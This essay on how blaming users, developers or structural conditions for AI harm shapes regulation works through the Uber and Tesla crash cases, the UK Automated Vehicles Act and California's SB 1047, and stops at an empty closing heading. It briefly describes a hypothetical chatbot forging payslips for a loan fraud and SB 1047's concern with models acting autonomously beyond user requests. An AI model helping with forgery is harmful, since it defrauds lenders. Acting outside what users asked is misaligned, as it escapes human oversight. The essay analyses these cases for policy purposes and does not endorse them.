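# How blaming users or AI systems for harm shapes what the law regulates

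## Who can be blamed for harm from AI, and what a law can regulate

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to a harm, people can blame the system itself, the person who used it, the company that built it, the company that put it into a product, or the conditions in which these people and companies worked. An attribution is a claim about who or what caused a harm and should answer for it. Victims, companies, prosecutors and legislators often make different attributions about the same event.

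Who or what gets blamed for harm from AI matters because a law has to put its duty or penalty on a regulatory target, which can be a person, an act, a product or an organisation. A legislature that traces AI-assisted fraud to dishonest users may create a criminal offence, while one that traces it to badly built software may require tests before release. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press calls all of them "AI legislation", though some concern fake videos and others concern biased decision software or rogue systems.

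### The chain from developer to victim

A developer builds and trains an AI model. A deployer uses the model in a product or service, such as a hiring tool or a companion chatbot. A user operates or instructs the product, and the victim may be the user or someone who never used it. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a longer chain of seven stages, with chip makers, cloud computing firms and data suppliers before the developer, and enabling platforms between the deployer and the user. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and runs the Gemini chatbot. Because of this overlap, Curl and Rozenshtein want lawmakers to regulate by role, regardless of who performs it.

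Legislators can regulate the user, by creating a criminal offence or requiring an identity check before access. They can also regulate the act or the content, for instance by banning the publication of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images), whatever tool made them. Rules for deployers can cover measures such as filters, age limits and incident reports. Rules for the model usually require tests, and rules for the company may require it to publish safety plans or pay for damage.

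What triggers a legal duty doesn't always determine who must fulfill it. A use-based rule depends on what someone does with an AI system, such as screening job applicants. A model-based rule depends on features of the model, such as its capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it. An entity-based rule depends on features of the company, such as its size or research spending. Legislators can also write a liability shield, which protects a company from penalties or lawsuits over what others do with its product.

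These targets do not include the AI system itself, because nobody can fine or imprison it. A lawmaker who blames the system still has to place the duty on a person or a company. In 2025, California passed Assembly Bill 316, which stops defendants from denying responsibility on the ground that an AI agent acted autonomously.

Each target also has practical drawbacks that have little to do with blame. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that rules near the start of the chain are blunt. A limit on chip sales hinders medical research as much as weapons work, since both need the same chips. Rules for users can separate good purposes from bad ones, but regulators find it harder to watch a scattered population than a few large firms. Research on deterrence also suggests that the certainty of getting caught matters far more than the severity of the punishment, which weakens the case for long sentences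 for users.

### Misuse, system failure and structural harm

By 2019 most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structural harm. Misuse is harm from a person using an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, as when a fraudster automates deceptive messages. System failure, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe call accident risk, is harm from the system's own errors, design or unrequested behaviour. Their typical example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Structural harm arises from incentives and the combined actions of many people or organisations, with no single misuser or faulty system.

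Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that someone who asks only about the older categories, misuse and accidents, tends to look at the last step before the harm, however long the causal chain. The remedies then address only that step: ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead ask how much less danger there would have been if one person had behaved differently, for example if a criminal had lacked access to the tool or an engineer had been more patient. Sometimes the danger would have dropped sharply, but in many situations it would have stayed about the same. In those situations, they suggest, it is more useful to ask how conditions became so dangerous than what triggered the harm.

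Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, which would make the death a system failure. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

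The example is persuasive, but it also shows how similar a structural explanation can be to an ordinary accusation against a company. Uber's engineers made a decision that a court could call negligent without any theory of incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that within one country, legislatures, agencies and courts can relieve this sort of pressure with regulation and liability rules that bind everyone. Their harder cases are international. If AI let one state track another's missile submarines, the threatened state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if nothing malfunctioned and nobody committed a crime. No authority has power over both states, so the remedy has to be an agreement with common definitions, some means of monitoring and a credible punishment for breaking it.

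### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher David Krueger argued that the older terms, "accident" and "misuse", are not only incomplete but also misplace the blame. Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, is about existential risk ("x-risk"), in particular the chance that AI causes human extinction. In Krueger's view, calling a catastrophe an accident excuses the people who built and released the technology, some of whom almost certainly knew better. Calling it misuse suggests that they set out to do harm, but hardly anybody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little existential risk in exchange for a large personal benefit, and that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural in this sense, like climate change. Krueger clarified that the objection is mainly to treating every harm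 as either an accident or misuse.

Several readers disputed what the words imply. John Wentworth associated "accident" with industrial accidents, where people fail to address a painfully obvious danger. Rohin Shah noted that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. He said "structural" is the word that sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" conclude that developers need only take more care, and overlook the incentives that discourage it.

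Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between accidents and misuse because newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that a villain would tell it to. He wanted a short way to say that the people who switched it on never wanted that outcome. Rob Bensinger also drew the line by what the developers intended. By that test, a would-be dictator losing control of an AI counts as an accident, because the dictator's wishes no longer affect the result. But Byrnes came to agree that the two categories do not cover every case. Neither word fits a case where two countries at war each set a powerful AI to win and humanity dies in the crossfire.

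A commenter, zeshen, drew a comparison with guns, where safety protocols help prevent mix-ups of real and prop guns, legislation and security help prevent school shootings, and better international relations help prevent war. Krueger allowed that the distinction may be useful in very limited contexts but rejected the analogy. For lawmaking, zeshen seems to have the stronger argument, because different causes do call for different remedies. Krueger is right, though, that intention alone is a poor way to sort cases. Sebastian Farquhar read the post as pointing to a large class of harms that are negligent but unintended, and much of the law of responsibility deals with such harms. "System failure" is a somewhat safer term than "accident" here because it identifies where the harm arose and leaves open whether anyone was careless.

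### Stone's causal stories

In 1989 the political scientist Deborah Stone set out a theory of such disputes. She described how people in politics tell causal stories, which are accounts of how a problem came about and who is responsible for it. She sorted these stories into four types, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* illustrates.

An accidental cause is fate, luck or nature, as in a flood or some kinds of illness. It has no culprit, so government can only offer relief, insurance or better preparation. An intentional cause is someone knowingly doing harm. The chapter's example is the cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of the danger, and the obvious remedy is punishment or prohibition. An inadvertent cause is a well-meant action with unwanted effects. The No Child Left Behind Act, a 2001 US law meant to close gaps in achievement, led schools to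 teach to the test and neglect art, history and music. The culprit in such cases acted in ignorance or without enough thought, so reformers propose better information, training or a duty to take care.

Mechanical causes are the type closest to AI. Stone describes them as involving things without a will that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences", and includes officials who follow a rule to the letter. Whoever set up the machine is responsible, and the remedy is to redesign it or impose a duty on its controller. The chapter's example is the false ballistic missile alert that Hawaii sent in 2018. A person made the mistake, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. Investigators will want better-trained operators if they consider only the person's mistake, but different software if they go on to examine the flaw.

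A chatbot that invents facts doesn't fit the mechanical type of cause, because a mechanical cause, as Stone describes it, carries out what somebody wanted, and nobody asked for the invented facts. The chatbot's maker can present the error as accidental, an unavoidable quirk of a new technology, while a critic can present it as inadvertent, the result of too little testing. The technical facts may be the same in both accounts, but only in the critic's account is anyone to blame. Structural harm fits the four types even less well. It resembles inadvertent harm, because the actors do things on purpose without intending the result, but no single actor's carelessness explains it.

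### One fraud, four descriptions

A hypothetical case shows how a description of harm leads to a rule. A developer trains a general-purpose language model. A small company uses it to build a budgeting app with a chatbot that helps people fill in forms. A customer tells the chatbot that they are unemployed, then asks for three months of payslips and a letter from an employer, which the chatbot writes. Relying on these documents, a bank lends the customer $30,000 and is never repaid.

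A prosecutor would call this a crime. The customer lied to get a loan, and could have done the same without the chatbot, using a word processor and taking more time. In Stone's terms, the cause is intentional, and the target is the user or the act. Fraud is already an offence, so a legislature could go further by lengthening the sentence for fraud committed with AI, or by making app companies check their customers' identities so that the police can find them. The same description supports a liability shield for the developer and the app company, since neither of them lied to the bank. None of these measures would make the chatbot less likely to help the next customer commit fraud.

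The bank's lawyers may prefer to call the chatbot defective. It forged payslips for someone who had just mentioned having no job, and a developer could foresee such requests. This is foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong use that a maker could reasonably expect and may therefore have to guard against. A law based on this view would require the developer to test the model for forgery before release and train it to refuse, or would let the bank sue if the developer did neither. Responsibility passes through the machine to its developer, as in Stone's mechanical type. But payroll trainers and software testers need specimen payslips too, so a blanket refusal would block legitimate uses, and a determined forger could still use another model or ordinary editing software.

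If the developer supplied a filter that catches forged documents, and the app company switched it off because it slowed the chatbot, the cause is inadvertent, since the company was careless but meant no harm. A legislator who accepts this account will require deployers to keep safeguards running, review suspicious requests and report incidents. These duties don't address a customer who runs an open-weight model at home, because anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and run them without a deployer or the developer's oversight.

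An economist might trace the harm further back, to competition. Rival apps had no filter, and customers left whenever the chatbot hesitated. The developer had cut its testing short to release ahead of a competitor. The bank approved the loan in four minutes, without calling the employer, because other banks did the same. If the app company alone had been more careful, the customer would have used another app. On this account, a rule has to apply to all competitors, such as minimum tests for every developer above a certain size, one filter standard for all apps, or a shared service through which lenders confirm wages. Such rules take a long time to negotiate, and they don't punish anyone for the lost $30,000.

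All four descriptions can be true of the same loan, so the facts alone don't determine which one to use. One principle in tort law, the law of compensation for harm, partly avoids the question of blame by placing liability on the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest, as a starting point, that this may mean holding developers and deployers liable for unpredictable system failures and end users liable for intentional misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest liability along the whole production chain. They admit that people will disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. In the case of the loan, it may well be the bank, which only had to make a phone call to prevent the harm, though few people would call the bank the culprit.

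### Whether blame chooses the target or follows it

One claim about AI regulation is that blame for a harm influences what the law targets. On this view, once people accept an account of who or what is to blame, legislators write a rule for that culprit. Psychology may partly explain this. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reviews research finding that people tend to feel anger when they hold an individual responsible and sympathy when they see a structural cause, and that they tend to underestimate how much the situation influences others' behavior. The paper also links blaming individuals to exceptional, case-by-case remedies instead of general reform.

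Blaming someone for a harm does not always mean holding them responsible for preventing future harm. *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility for a synthetic-biology product, included a scenario in which children fell ill from meat. Most participants blamed the retailer who delivered the meat rather than the product's developers, yet they gave the retailer only limited responsibility for preventing future harm. The study hypothesizes that people blame the nearest cause but consider earlier causes when they think about prevention. If so, voters could blame a user for a harm and still favour rules for the developer.

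The rival claim is that people with a stake in the outcome first choose what they want the law to regulate, then assign blame to justify that choice. Textbooks treat this as normal politics. *Establishing Causality*, from the same textbook as the chapter on Stone, describes causal stories as a means of persuading policymakers to adopt a specific solution. *Addressing the policy cacophony does not require more evidence*, an article on obesity, explains that stakeholders have a vested interest in promoting their own account of a problem because the accepted account shapes the response.

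When the World Health Organization consulted on its alcohol strategy, for example, some submissions blamed the harm on a minority who do not drink "responsibly", a word none of them defined. *A Framing Analysis of Consultation Submissions on the WHO Global Strategy* found that private-sector bodies made this argument most often, and a rule aimed at irresponsible drinkers would not restrict sellers. But Latvia's agriculture ministry and Estonia's social affairs ministry made the same argument, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation.

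Reformers also choose how to explain a harm. *The origins of California's gun violence restraining order law* describes how the law's advocates worked to define gun violence as a problem of behaviour rather than mental illness. They had a tactical reason to do this, since defenders of the status quo can blame mental illness to shift attention from firearms to mental health care.

Blame and law do not always move together, as the history of measles shows. In *Measles, Media and Memory*, Conis and Hoenicke (2021) studied 309 articles from two California newspapers, from the arrival of the vaccine in 1963 to the Disneyland outbreak of 2015. Over that period, journalists shifted the blame from nature to government and then to individuals who believed or spread misinformation. In Conis and Hoenicke's reading, policy moved the other way, toward a larger federal role in overseeing and providing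 vaccines and wider powers to require vaccination. The mismatch is only partial, because vaccination requirements apply to parents, including those the newspapers had come to blame.

For AI, one way to judge between the two claims is to look at the order of events. If blame shapes what the law regulates, the accepted account of a harm should change before the target of regulation does, and lawmakers should act even when powerful companies object. If interests shape it instead, the same company or campaign group should explain harms differently in different disputes while asking for much the same rule, and that rule may well have been drafted before the harm its sponsors cite.

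## Driver-assistance crashes: from careless drivers to the design of the car

The dispute over whether to blame users or systems has run longest over cars. In 2016, a driver died in Florida with Tesla's Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system performs the entire driving task, at least on certain roads or in certain conditions. Companies testing such systems have often put a person behind the wheel to catch mistakes. When that person or a Tesla driver fails to step in, carelessness is the obvious explanation.

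### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

Yavapai County reviewed the case because neighbouring Maricopa County, where Tempe is located, had once joined Uber in a public safety campaign (Jones Day, *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, 2019). In March 2019 Yavapai County's prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, WAMC (2019) reported. According to Smart Cities Dive, she also wanted the police to gather more evidence about Vasquez, including an expert analysis of what someone in the driver's seat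 would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) records both sides' arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had sent her out without a second employee, making a crash only a matter of time.

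The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, supported both. It does not assign legal fault, but it does name a probable cause, which in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this, saying the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

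The NTSB also described a car badly prepared for an ordinary hazard. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the engineers had built in a one-second delay before hard braking, in case of false alarms. They had also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

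Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it did this for the sake of appearances, but the NTSB says it was to avoid possible interference between the two companies' radars. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash using a standard Volvo of the same model. With its emergency brake on, the car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

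Supervision at Uber was weak too. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

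Prosecuting Vasquez could not correct any of this. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within days of the crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, well before anyone was charged, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's automatic braking on and installed cameras that alerted a supervisor when an operator looked away. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing. As of November 2019, the state still had no such process, so another company could have tested there the way Uber had.

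### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the people operating it can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, even though they had limited control over the system, and that this protects the technology's reputation. Soon after the Tempe crash, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the backup driver.

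Elish's older examples come from nuclear power and aviation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, headlines blamed human error. The operators had misjudged the cooling water level, but the control room had no direct indicator of it. In 2009, an Air France jet's autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic when ice blocked the plane's sensors. The pilots had to take over, and two of them had little experience outside highly automated aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Anything that goes wrong after that looks like pilot error, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly.

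Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, while the causes are still unclear.

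The concept fits Vasquez only in part. She had enough control to stop the car and knew that Uber banned phones while driving, so blaming her was accurate but incomplete, which is not quite the misattribution that Elish defines. But an NTSB board member pointed out that she had already made the same trip 73 times without trouble. Investigators call the effect automation complacency, meaning that people watch a system less carefully the more reliably it works. Vasquez was responsible for looking at her phone, and Uber for a safety plan that depended on one person staying alert through a long, uneventful routine.

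### Autopilot and the regulator

Tesla made a similar demand of ordinary customers, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, accepted it at first. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Autopilot in 2016 and closed it without identifying a defect trend, reasoning that the system required the driver's full and continual attention. Tesla had also added a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored the warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

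A second investigation reached a different conclusion. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, for example because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into these groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
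| The car left the road on a wet or otherwise slippery surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal collisions were fatal, killing 14 people. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal collisions. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. Drivers often braked in the last second or not at all.

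These figures alone could have supported a campaign against distracted driving, but two further findings supported a case against the car's design. First, the drivers had been meeting Tesla's test of attention when they crashed. Fortune (2022) had already reported the early finding that in many cases drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still did nothing to avoid the crash. Second, other carmakers had designed their systems differently. If a Tesla driver corrected the steering by hand, the car resisted and then switched the automatic steering off, while rival systems allowed the correction and later resumed steering. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining such a capable system with such weak checks on the driver. It also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

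The investigation did not establish that Autopilot users crash more often than other drivers. Tesla automatically receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Without a reliable count of crashes, NHTSA relied on the circumstances of individual ones. Those circumstances are good evidence that better controls could have prevented some of the crashes, but they don't show whether the system makes driving more dangerous overall.

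In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars. In its filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers, and promised more effective warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury considered these questions in a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who was with her.

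Tesla blamed McGee and had considerable evidence against him. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he had pressed the accelerator himself to exceed the 45 mph limit and was using Autopilot on a road where the instructions said not to use it. The same defence had worked in an earlier trial over a fatal crash, where the driver had been drinking. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot.

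In June 2025 the judge, Beth Bloom, ruled that a jury could find the design defective either because Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot on roads it could not handle or because Tesla did too little to make sure drivers paid attention. According to a case summary by Quimbee, the car had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and one of the pedestrians, so its limits on such roads were not simply a failure to detect objects.

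McGee's record gave both sides evidence. He had struck out 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on the day of the crash. Tesla's lawyers argued that this showed he was a reckless driver. But a strikeout lasted only until the driver shifted the car into park and back into drive, so the record also suggested that Tesla's rule didn't work, even on a driver whose inattention the car had repeatedly detected. An expert for the plaintiffs argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, but Bloom let the jury decide.

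One distracted driver is weak evidence of a defect, since people also text in cars with no automation. Hundreds of drivers making the same mistake is stronger evidence, because the manufacturer can then expect others to make it. Predictability alone isn't enough, though, because carmakers can also predict speeding, and few people call every fast car defective. The plaintiffs also needed evidence that Tesla had encouraged the mistake or could have prevented it at a reasonable cost. That evidence included the brief lockout and Tesla's marketing, such as a 2016 video, later found to have been staged, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons".

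In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, Fintool reported. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). The verdict treated both the driver's carelessness and the car's design as causes of the death.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

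Business groups have supported the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies argue that the verdict would expand product liability into a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. This is a serious objection to a rule based on foreseeability alone, but it is weaker here because NHTSA found that Tesla lagged behind its competitors. The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets, focuses on the punitive damages. Its lawyer argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the $200 million has no legal basis because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". However, McGee's larger share of the fault doesn't determine how bad Tesla's own conduct was.

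The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news site relaying Electrek's reporting, reports that they argue excessive awards discourage useful innovation. It adds that about three weeks before they filed, the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee received $25,000 from a political committee linked to one of Tesla's lobbying firms. The journalist who first reported the timing cautioned that the firm has many clients, so nobody can tie the money to Tesla.

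A bill proposed by Florida senator Tom Leek would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but he can introduce it again. NHTSA and the jury had already moved part of the blame from drivers to Tesla when the bill reached its committee, which gives some support to the view that blame comes first and interested parties respond.

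### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

US courts divide responsibility after a crash. With the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the British Parliament tried to do much of this in advance. Under the Act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it has a feature that its makers intend to let it travel autonomously and that can do so safely and legally. The test depends on the location and circumstances of the journey, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in towns. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government's authorisation must specify those places and circumstances, and how the driver turns the feature on and off. Authorised vehicles are meant to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

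Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Shakespeare Martineau notes that a licensed operator must also oversee vehicles that need nobody at the controls. A person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself.

A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. If the car runs a red light, for instance, the person in the seat is not a criminal for failing to stop it. This protection has limits:

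- It covers signals and lighting, but not the condition or qualifications of the driver, so it is no defence for someone who is drunk or has no licence.
- After taking back control, people can still have immunity for the results of what the car did earlier, but not if their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.
- It is subject to further exceptions in section 48 of the Act.

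The Act avoids a moral crumple zone by deciding beforehand whether the person has to watch the road. It offers much less protection to the drivers in NHTSA's investigation, because Autopilot, as Tesla sold it, required constant supervision. Its users would still count as drivers and have no immunity. The largest group of semi-automated cars therefore remains under the older rules, which make inattention the driver's offence.

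Much of the scheme is also unfinished. The section of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defining a user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law, and some provisions are still not in force. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* warns that the legislation gives little detail and that ministers will have to settle much of the division of liability in later regulations.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

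Blaming drivers was partly right, because Vasquez and McGee both had time to prevent a death and were not looking at the road. A rule that excused them would remove a reason for other drivers to pay attention, and no warning system can keep every driver alert. But sentencing one driver changes that person's behaviour and perhaps deters a few others, while a change to Autopilot's software can reach two million cars. When so many people make the same mistake, the manufacturer is often the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

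This reasoning is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. A car has one task, on roads that officials can list, and the law already sets a standard for driving well, so investigators can say when a driver should have braked and whether a system was suitable for a given road. Users may ask a language model for anything from a poem to a diagnosis or a payslip, so regulators could not authorise it by location and circumstance, as British ministers can authorise a car.

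Drivers also misuse these systems for different reasons than fraudsters misuse chatbots. McGee did not want to crash, so a louder alarm or a longer lockout would have served his interests. A fraudster wants the harmful result and will look for a way around the safeguard. The difference is one of degree, since some Tesla owners also got around a safeguard by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the steering wheel to imitate a hand. But a camera can check whether a driver is looking at the road, while nothing comparable can check what a chatbot's user intends.

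Some of the evidence from the car cases would still be useful against an AI company: records of repeated misuse, safer designs by competitors, and advertising that overstated what the product could do. This evidence is relevant to foreseeable misuse, which EU law also recognises, and to the user-misuse defence OpenAI has raised in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The comparison works best where a deployer has restricted a general model to one job, such as screening job applicants. The deployer can then say what the system is for, and a regulator can test whether it does that job safely with its likely users.

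## California's SB 1047 and the argument for regulating use instead of models

In 2024, California's legislature tried to assign responsibility for AI disasters before any had happened. The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) would have put duties on the companies that train the most expensive AI models, regardless of how people later used them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that SB 1047 mainly concerned the development process, while other state bills of the time dealt with harmful outputs such as misinformation or discrimination.

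Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it took no account of where and how people would use a model. Many of the bill's critics went further and argued that the law should regulate only the use of AI.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that adapted such a model through further training, known as fine-tuning, also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant:

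- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of similar severity

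Under SB 1047, a developer would have had much the same duty whether a terrorist misused its model or the model caused harm unprompted. The bill's definition of "critical harm" excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a model, developers had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. These included model theft and cases of a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at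 the request of a user", if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, 10% would have been about $10 million.

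Two provisions of the bill dealt directly with blame. One required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, could be traced back to that model. The other voided any contract, including terms of service, that shifted liability for a developer's violations to its customers in exchange for access. The bill placed almost no duties on users. The closest thing to a user rule was an identity check, carried out by data-centre operators, on customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

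### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists them and opponents such as the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The employees attributed the danger to incentives that AI companies share, but the committee used their letter to support duties for individual developers.

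Supporters described those duties as modest. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The Assembly committee said the requirements were "not onerous" and did not amount to a licensing system.

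Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Anthropic had first sent a "Support if Amended" letter, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* credits the company with many of the last amendments, some of which weakened the bill. Anthropic also trains large models, so commercial interest alone does not explain who supported or opposed the bill. CBS News reported that startups and several Democratic members of Congress also fought it, and Newsom told a technology conference that it could have a "chilling effect on the industry".

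In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September 2024, Newsom made two main objections. He wrote that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions – so long as a large system deploys ...". He also warned that a law covering only the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

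Newsom's first objection is the weaker of the two, because SB 1047 put no duties on a business that used a large model to sort its email, and the developer's duties concerned only catastrophic harm. His second objection is right that a cheap model could be dangerous and escape the bill altogether. Addressing the first would narrow the law to risky settings, while addressing the second would extend it to more models. Neither objection justifies leaving developers unregulated. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols.

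Supporters of the bill rejected Newsom's reasoning. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz noted that the governor had been heavily lobbied and did not believe Newsom was sincere in calling the bill insufficiently comprehensive.

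### Whether harm comes from use

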